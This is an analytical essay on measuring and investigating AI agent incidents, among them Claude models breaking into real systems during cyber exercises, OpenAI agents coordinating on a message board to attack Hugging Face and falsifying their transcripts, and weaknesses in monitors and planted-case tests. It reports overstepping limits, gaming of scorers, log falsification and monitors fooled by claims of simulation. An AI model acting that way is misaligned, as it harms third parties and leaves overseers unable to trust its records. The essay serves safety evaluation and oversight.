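The way staff sorted the flags is a bigger weakness. The risk report says that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker's requests would have looked like normal work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 cases among the 378. Reading the other 348 would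 have taken little extra effort after a scan of 133 million exchanges.

Even a perfect search could establish only that nobody misused the models in those eleven months, not that the gap was safe. If one person in 100,000 would seek help with a biological weapon given the chance, a group of 50,000 would contain no such person about 61% of the time. The transcripts also do not show what people later did with the answers.

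Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. The inference is sound, because the gap lasted almost a year and covered a huge amount of use before anyone noticed it.

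A second failure on the same platforms was discovered only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the most capable of these models, without the blocking classifiers for biology.

The discovery of the classifier gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety assessment. Its February risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company has retroactively raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types from very low to low.

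### How the count and the explanation changed

Anthropic's two reports on the break-ins also differ in more than the number of incidents.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | A misconfiguration that exposed misaligned behaviour |

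The number of incidents rose from six to seven, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, from 4.3 per 100,000 (six in 141,006 runs) to 1.5 per 100 million (seven in 481 million transcripts). The models had not become any safer, but the larger total includes many transcripts in which a break-in over the internet was probably impossible. It also counts the logs of subagents, several of which may belong to one run.

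Even 141,006 may be too large a denominator. Anthropic claimed only that the model could have obtained internet access in those runs, though Mowshowitz writes as if it had open access in all of them. If only 1,000 of the runs had a working connection, for example, the rate among them would be 6 in 1,000. The counts are more useful as a minimum than as a basis for a rate, since Anthropic examined each case closely and notified the organisations affected.

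That minimum covers only one kind of incident, and only what Anthropic chose to publish. The Next Web reports that Anthropic blacked out the whole description of another incident in its August risk report. Anthropic had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the draft. The review called this incident one of the most informative about the alignment of the company's models and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract description of it.

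The change in Anthropic's explanation matters more than the additional incident. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed, arguably with good reason, that they were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them.

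Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The transcript accurately recorded what the model did and wrote, but on its own it was a poor guide to why the model acted.

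In July, Anthropic had also been encouraged that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been luck, although a model with many chances to stop might eventually do so.

The missed incident doesn't fit the July explanation either. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It then treated the third party's systems as part of the exercise. It tried to give up seven more times. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, so a belief in a simulation could explain at most two of the four incidents.

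Some revisions made the incidents look less serious. In July, Anthropic reported that the malicious package had run on 15 real systems. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware.

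## Experiments that compare sampled behaviour with known outcomes

Anthropic's searches found four incidents, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can measure that kind of error in an experiment. They can run a model on 100,000 requests, estimate its risk from 1,000 of them, and compare the estimate with what happens in the rest. They can also predict how often a new model will misbehave and check the prediction after its release, or test a monitor on a known incident.

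### Forecasting failures from near misses

If a model answers 1,000 harmful requests safely, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in 1,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 1,000 requests by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always look safe when tried once, but it is 100 times as likely to produce the behaviour as one with a probability of 1 in a million.

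Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. If that probability is written as 10⁻ˣ, *x* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests rises tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests puts the worst 1 in 100 requests at a probability of 1 in a million and the worst 1 in 1,000 at 1 in 10,000. *x* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold rise.

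| Requests | *x* | Probability for the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The actual method fits a line through the ten riskiest requests in the sample instead of two points. To test it, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

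The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. Some misses, mostly on tiny probabilities, were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50, even though most forecasts were much closer.

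A harmful answer that is very unlikely on any single request can become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, though they note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for models. Their experiment therefore shows how far one can extrapolate from a small sample, but not whether that sample represents later requests. They also tested increases in scale of at most a thousandfold, while a popular model may receive billions of requests.

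### Making rare failures easier to measure

Two papers from 2026 address different weaknesses of such forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* deals with rare kinds of input that the sample lacks. Its method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs at random into a small part and a large part, uses the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large part, and trains the model to reduce the forecast's error. The paper reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety or performance. But both parts come from the same set, so this training gives no direct evidence about a kind of input missing from the whole set.

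*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling a deliberately less safe version of the model, which fails more often, and correcting for the difference. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in a million tries, and the less safe version does so once in 100. Researchers who sample 10,000 answers from the less safe version will see about 100 harmful ones. If the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of them, each counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.01 harmful answers in 10,000, or 1 in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

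The estimate will be too low if the original model can fail in ways that the less safe version rarely does. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* adds that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, which is a serious objection for agents that can act on real systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

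### Predictions from real conversations

Real conversations should resemble future use better than requests that researchers invent. In December 2025, OpenAI published work on evaluations built from users' conversations with its released models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use slightly refined versions of that work's categories of misaligned behaviour and report how their predictions turned out.

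They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its replies in live conversations. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, live |
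|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 such predictions for three releases, most were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the live rate, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Part of that correlation exists because common kinds of misbehaviour stay common from one model to the next. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a company learns which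 categories those are only after the release.

The evidence for the simulation is stronger when it is compared with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Where the rate of a kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. The evidence on exact rates is weaker. The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release and revised them after it, using an improved simulation, but before looking at the results. The simulation's advantage was statistically significant for the revised predictions (p = 0.006) but not for the original ones (p = 0.13). After the researchers corrected two errors in the data, the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047).

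The worst prediction, for the pretended searches, was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own live conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the test environment. The test environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

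Comparing predictions with live rates can't reveal errors that affect both. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts before and after the release, the predicted and live rates can match exactly while both are half the true rate. Both rates also exclude business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the study's accuracy is no evidence about those groups. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

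OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers usually can't get recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still small enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare.

### Harm in 82% of runs and in 0.004%

A sample of ordinary conversations will seldom contain the situation in which Claude models broke into real systems, so Anthropic recreated it in a simulated capture-the-flag exercise. A configuration error meant that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an AI auditor simulated the surroundings, including the internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Claude Mythos 5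 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, too small a difference to rank them.

Anthropic's July review had found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. The 82% is roughly 19,000 times as high, but the two figures measure different things:

overall rate = share of runs in which the situation arises × rate of harm in that situation

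The simulation estimates only the last factor, for one model at a time. The review's figure is the product of all the factors, averaged over several models and many exercises. Most of those exercises probably offered a permitted solution or had no working route to the internet. If harm occurs only in situations like the simulated one, and at a rate of 82%, six affected runs would imply the situation arose about 7 times in the 141,006 runs. At 22%, the simulated rate for Opus 4.7, it would have arisen about 27 times. Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six affected runs.

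A model that behaves better in the situation can still cause more incidents if it gets into the situation more often. If Mythos 5 faced it in 1 of every 100,000 runs and Opus 5 faced it in 10 of every 100,000, then at the simulated rates Mythos 5 would cause 0.8 incidents per 100,000 runs and Opus 5 would cause 3.1.

Neither 82% nor 0.004% measures how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The 141,006 runs came from cybersecurity evaluations, which Anthropic considers unusually likely to produce it because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Anthropic also doesn't know how often customers' use involves impossible tasks with unclear limits. To find out, it would have to count such tasks in a sample of transcripts, including those in which the model gave up.

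### Whether a simulation can stand for real use

The simulated rates may be too high. The auditor tried to draw out misbehaviour, and Anthropic expects a fixed environment to produce less of it. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. A model that attacks a system it believes is simulated may not attack a real one.

That objection is weaker for Mythos 5 than for a model that can reliably tell a simulation from reality. During its real incident, Mythos 5 also wrote, wrongly, that its surroundings were simulated, so how a model behaves when it believes it is in a simulation matters in practice. But the simulation is a poor guide to the incident with Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission.

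The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic ran a second set of simulations with coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its isolated environment.

| Model | Severe harm in the cybersecurity task | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
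| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in one column and slightly worse in the other. Opus 5's behaviour varied even more when Anthropic replayed the real transcripts up to a decisive moment and let other models choose the next step. It held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost never in the internal research model incident. The replays are realistic in that the earlier evidence came from real systems, but they put Opus 5 in the middle of an attack that another model had begun. A single percentage for how dangerous a model is would depend mostly on which scenarios the tester picked.

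A simulation in which nothing goes wrong is hard to interpret, because the scenario may be unable to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Because the scenario could produce an attack, the production models' results are more informative, at least about attacks that result from this kind of training.

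OpenAI's method avoids some of these problems by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified about 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Models should therefore be less likely to behave differently in the simulation.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks. OpenAI used another model to imitate the responses of their tools, and a third to pick which of two sessions was real. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that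 random guessing would produce.

Even a convincing simulation may give the wrong rate, so the best evidence that its rates are accurate is a record of correct predictions. OpenAI has such a record for fairly common misbehaviour in chat, although some of its predictions were far off. Anthropic has no rate from live use to compare with its simulated rate of 82%, and it can't safely get one by leaving real systems exposed. Its simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses to fix and for checking whether a new model still has them.

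### Testing monitors on the known incidents

Once a company has the transcript of an incident, it can check which of its monitors would have detected the incident. Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers normally block customers' requests for help with attacks. The classifier for auto mode, a setting in which its coding agent works with less supervision, denies individual dangerous actions. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

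| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most, because the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The monitor caught the incident with the internal research model largely because that model's own text identified the harm. A monitor that relies on a model's own account works best when that account correctly describes what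 the model is doing.

The cyber classifiers got a perfect score, but they reacted within the first part of the instructions. Those instructions openly describe an exercise in attacking computers, so the classifiers would have stopped harmless runs of the same exercise too. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations. A test that contains only incidents can measure recall, but not how many false alarms a monitor raises.

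Three incidents are also too few to measure recall well. The offline monitor would have caught two of them, which is compatible with a true recall as low as 14%. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, with that behaviour in mind. They could perform much worse on an unfamiliar incident.

### Planted test cases

Because real incidents are scarce, companies also plant artificial ones and estimate a monitor's recall from the share it finds. If reviewers don't know which cases are artificial, the test can cover the whole process, including the filters and the people who dismiss false alarms.

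Planted cases are often easier to find than real ones. Someone writing a transcript of sabotage tends to make the sabotage clear, and may know what the monitor looks for. A real incident can involve more than a thousand actions, most of them routine, and the model may describe each step as permitted. Test cases written by a model may also have features that a similar model recognises easily.

Suppose a company plants 80 blatant cases and 20 subtle ones, and its monitor finds 78 of the blatant cases and 8 of the subtle ones. Measured recall is 86%. If real incidents are 20% blatant and 80% subtle, recall for them is only about 52%:

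0.2 × 78/80 + 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.515

The company can correct its estimate only if it knows the mix of real incidents, and it knows that mix mainly from the incidents it has already found.

Anthropic's supervising model for coding sessions found at least 91% of planted incidents in early 2026, but Anthropic's later offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-ins. One miss is consistent with a recall of 91%, since a monitor with that recall would miss at least one of three incidents about a quarter of the time. The reason for the miss is more worrying, because sincere-sounding claims that the environment is fake could lead a monitor to miss many similar incidents, and a set of planted cases without such claims would not reveal the problem.

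Companies can make planted cases more realistic by adapting transcripts of real incidents, or by collecting transcripts from models trained to misbehave, whose actions nobody scripted. They can also use OpenAI's check for simulated tools and test whether another model can tell planted transcripts from real ones.

Planted cases could also test assumptions that are now hard to verify. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming that their method would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence for this assumption was that the method would have found the pretended searches before GPT-5.1 was released, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour. Planting ten examples each of several invented behaviours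 would be a better test, though it could not cover a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

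## Outside investigators with access to part of the record

When a company investigates its own models, it decides which transcripts to search and what to publish. Outside investigators can question those decisions, but they depend on the company for access. The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August.

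### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which made the task impossible for many agents.

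The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July, one of them started leaving messages in a shared store of software packages, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could simply have submitted the codes.

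Some agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet on 10 July, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched if it launched 20,000, and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The rate depends mostly on whether an agent had found the board, so none of these percentages apply to agents without such a board.

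The figure of 700 also depends on a broad definition of taking part, which covers any agent that did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching for credentials. Some of these agents may have helped only briefly.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and then asked them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
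|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Able to reconstruct the agents' joint projects; found falsified transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

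For the last visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent in the new set, though for six they could not find the exact action that sent the message. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support that conclusion, because its 95% lower confidence bound is just over 95%. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

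This check works because the board is a second record, which OpenAI did not compile. The check can't reveal agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because they would not appear in the board's messages or in transcripts chosen for mentioning it.

### What was out of scope or unavailable

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Much of what an outsider might want to know lay outside the agreed questions or the available data:

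- **Earlier and later events.** Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they got further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- **Other victims.** The investigators did not assess whether agents used the board to attack anyone else.
- **Causes and wider risk.** They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse.
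- **OpenAI's response.** They did not assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.
- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not test it.
- **Raw data.** They could request datasets but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- **Other channels.** Agents also communicated in places that the main record of the board did not cover, though the investigators believe this was a small share.

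The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what happened on the board in one week, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face was the only target. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents.

### One coordinator and a sample of 30

One agent took over much of the planning from the agent that had started the board. The new planner gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

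The estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%. If the sample represents the 1,200 agents on the board, between about 180 and 590 of them received such assignments. That supports a claim that the coordinator reached a large group, but not a precise estimate of the group's size. A sample of 300 with the same percentage would have narrowed the interval to about 25% to 35%. The estimate doesn't cover the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board.

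The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The count would miss any assignment in a missing part of a transcript, and an agent that received an assignment did not necessarily carry it out.

### Investigators who relied on AI

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because there were more than a thousand and many were millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have its model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. The model once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

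GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had proposed malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. They found no case of the model lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed one.

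The investigators accordingly call their answers preliminary, give most counts as approximate, and say that they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can read themselves. Some of their results also changed with the method. When they searched for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, they counted at least 20% of agents under a narrow definition and around 50% under earlier, looser ones.

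These qualifications matter most for claims that something did not happen. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found between three and six that considered it and none that did. The model used for the search makes mistakes, so it could have missed a few warnings in a group of 1,200 agents. The finding that hardly any agents warned anyone is much more reliable, because it would be wrong only if the model had missed a great many warnings.

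### When the agents falsify the record

The investigators found that agents had deliberately created false entries in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, so those parts of the transcripts did not show what the agents had done. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer they imagined, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

The 7% figure is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. If the search found only half of the falsified transcripts, the true share is about 15%. An earlier search for deception had not picked up the false entries, and the investigators discovered them only when they followed up its results.

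But the 7% is a share of the transcripts, not of the whole record. All the false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise, and these entries have little effect on the main count. Even if the model had misjudged all 96 of those agents, the number that joined the attack would still be between about 600 and 800.

False entries are harder to deal with than missing ones. An auditor can notice that a session has no log, but a convincing false log looks like an ordinary session and lowers the recorded incident rate. Auditors are also less likely to find a transcript that an agent falsified well, so the known cases are probably the clumsiest, and counting them can't set an upper limit on the number of skilful ones.

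Wijk and colleagues argue that skilful falsification was unlikely. Altering a transcript without leaving any trace is much harder than running a simple test, and they would have expected to see attempts in between. The agents also discussed their progress on the board, and none claimed to have succeeded. This is a good argument, although the investigators admit they did not search the board thoroughly for such claims. They are less certain about deletion, because some agents tried to trigger a system reset that would have erased the latest part of their transcripts, and a successful attempt might have left no evidence.

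The best protection is a record that the agent can't change. The board helped because an agent that falsified its own transcript wouldn't necessarily have changed what others had written there. But OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, a day after agents are known to have had the access needed to edit it. Hugging Face's records were out of the agents' control once the company had shut them out, and those records match the transcripts on when that happened.

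### 44 incidents from four companies

In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies use and monitor them. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make the deployment hard to shut down.

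Part of the evidence is a list of incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the 44 cases came from:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked to remain anonymous | 2 |

After a quick review, METR picked its 18 incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. The 21 incidents from Anthropic and three from OpenAI mostly reflect how much each company publishes. None of the public cases came from Google or Meta, but that isn't evidence that their agents behave better. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents, but that share would have been different if it had picked 18 typical cases of cheating.

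METR also noted that no agent in the 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because an incident in which the agent successfully erased its traces would probably not be on the list. METR warns that companies may have failed to report, or to notice, much more severe incidents.

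### Leaving without telling anyone

The four companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report, but each could redact or anonymise its confidential information. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its information, and nobody outside would be told.

Suppose eight companies join an assessment and the assessors find serious weaknesses at four of them. If three of those four withdraw, the published report covers five companies, one of which has serious weaknesses, so the share appears to be 20% instead of 50%. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many companies joined. Announcing the participants at the start would solve the problem, because everyone would see who had left.

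The option can affect a report even if nobody uses it. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected how hard it argued against redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

These pressures all push towards a more favourable picture, so they cast more doubt on METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust than on its finding that they could start one. The evidence that agents could start one comes from companies that stayed and allowed METR to publish it. But agents at a company that withdrew might have been able to make one robust.

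### Weeks "without major incidents"

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents" or dramatic new displays of ability.

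The absence of major incidents counts as evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have caused one within those weeks, and someone would have noticed it, connected it to the model and made it public. Suppose METR had estimated before the model's release that it had a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of causing a publicly known incident in those weeks, the absence of one lowers the estimate to 0.2%. If that chance was only 5%, the estimate falls to 0.95%.

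Something like an attack on a hospital network would probably be noticed quickly, but most sabotage probably would not. The risks in Anthropic's report include hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data for future models and deliberately poor work on safety research. A model that did these things well would cause no visible incident for months. Several of them would also happen inside Anthropic, so weeks of public use give them no chance to occur.

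An incident can also go unnoticed when the company has the transcript. The January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 wasn't discovered until August. METR's statement was about public use of the released model, so the break-in doesn't contradict it. But when METR wrote its review in March, no one knew of the break-in yet, so a few weeks without a known incident were too short a time to rule out incidents of that kind.

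METR relied on more than the quiet weeks, and much of its review is critical. It listed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and inferred that there might be more. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but cautioned that it had not looked for cheating in the same way for both. It also recommended that Anthropic raise the share of coding activity it monitors from 10% to nearly 100%, which would make a quiet period more informative because much more of the activity would have been checked.

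In its review, METR also questions a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. Five first said that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, so the final count was zero. METR worried that the five had felt pressured to change them. If a company rechecks only the unwelcome answers, any corrections will make the result more reassuring.

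Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, a stronger power than the companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing.

### Whether narrow access is worth accepting

The objection to arrangements like OpenAI's is that a company can choose the dates and questions, redact the answers and still get credit for an independent investigation. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The alternative is a law requiring companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, so that access no longer depends on goodwill.

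METR's own standard for investigations is closer to the critics' standard than to the access it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, made shortly before the OpenAI investigation, that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out how the behaviour arose. In August, METR's researchers could neither run the main model nor analyse its training data.

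Wijk and colleagues defend the investigation as a valuable precedent, because OpenAI brought them in while its own staff were still working out what had happened. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove any non-public information other than the basic terms of the work. For example, it allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100.

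The course of the investigation supports their defence. OpenAI at first declined to collect the broader data the investigators asked for because it would take too long. After they showed that the first 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity, OpenAI supplied about a thousand more, which led to the discovery of the falsified transcripts. If the investigators had refused the original two days, outsiders might not have learned that the first set was so incomplete or that transcripts had been falsified. But OpenAI could have withheld the additional transcripts, and a company with more to hide might have done so. Voluntary investigations will therefore tend to be most complete at the most cooperative companies.

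### METR's investigation of Anthropic

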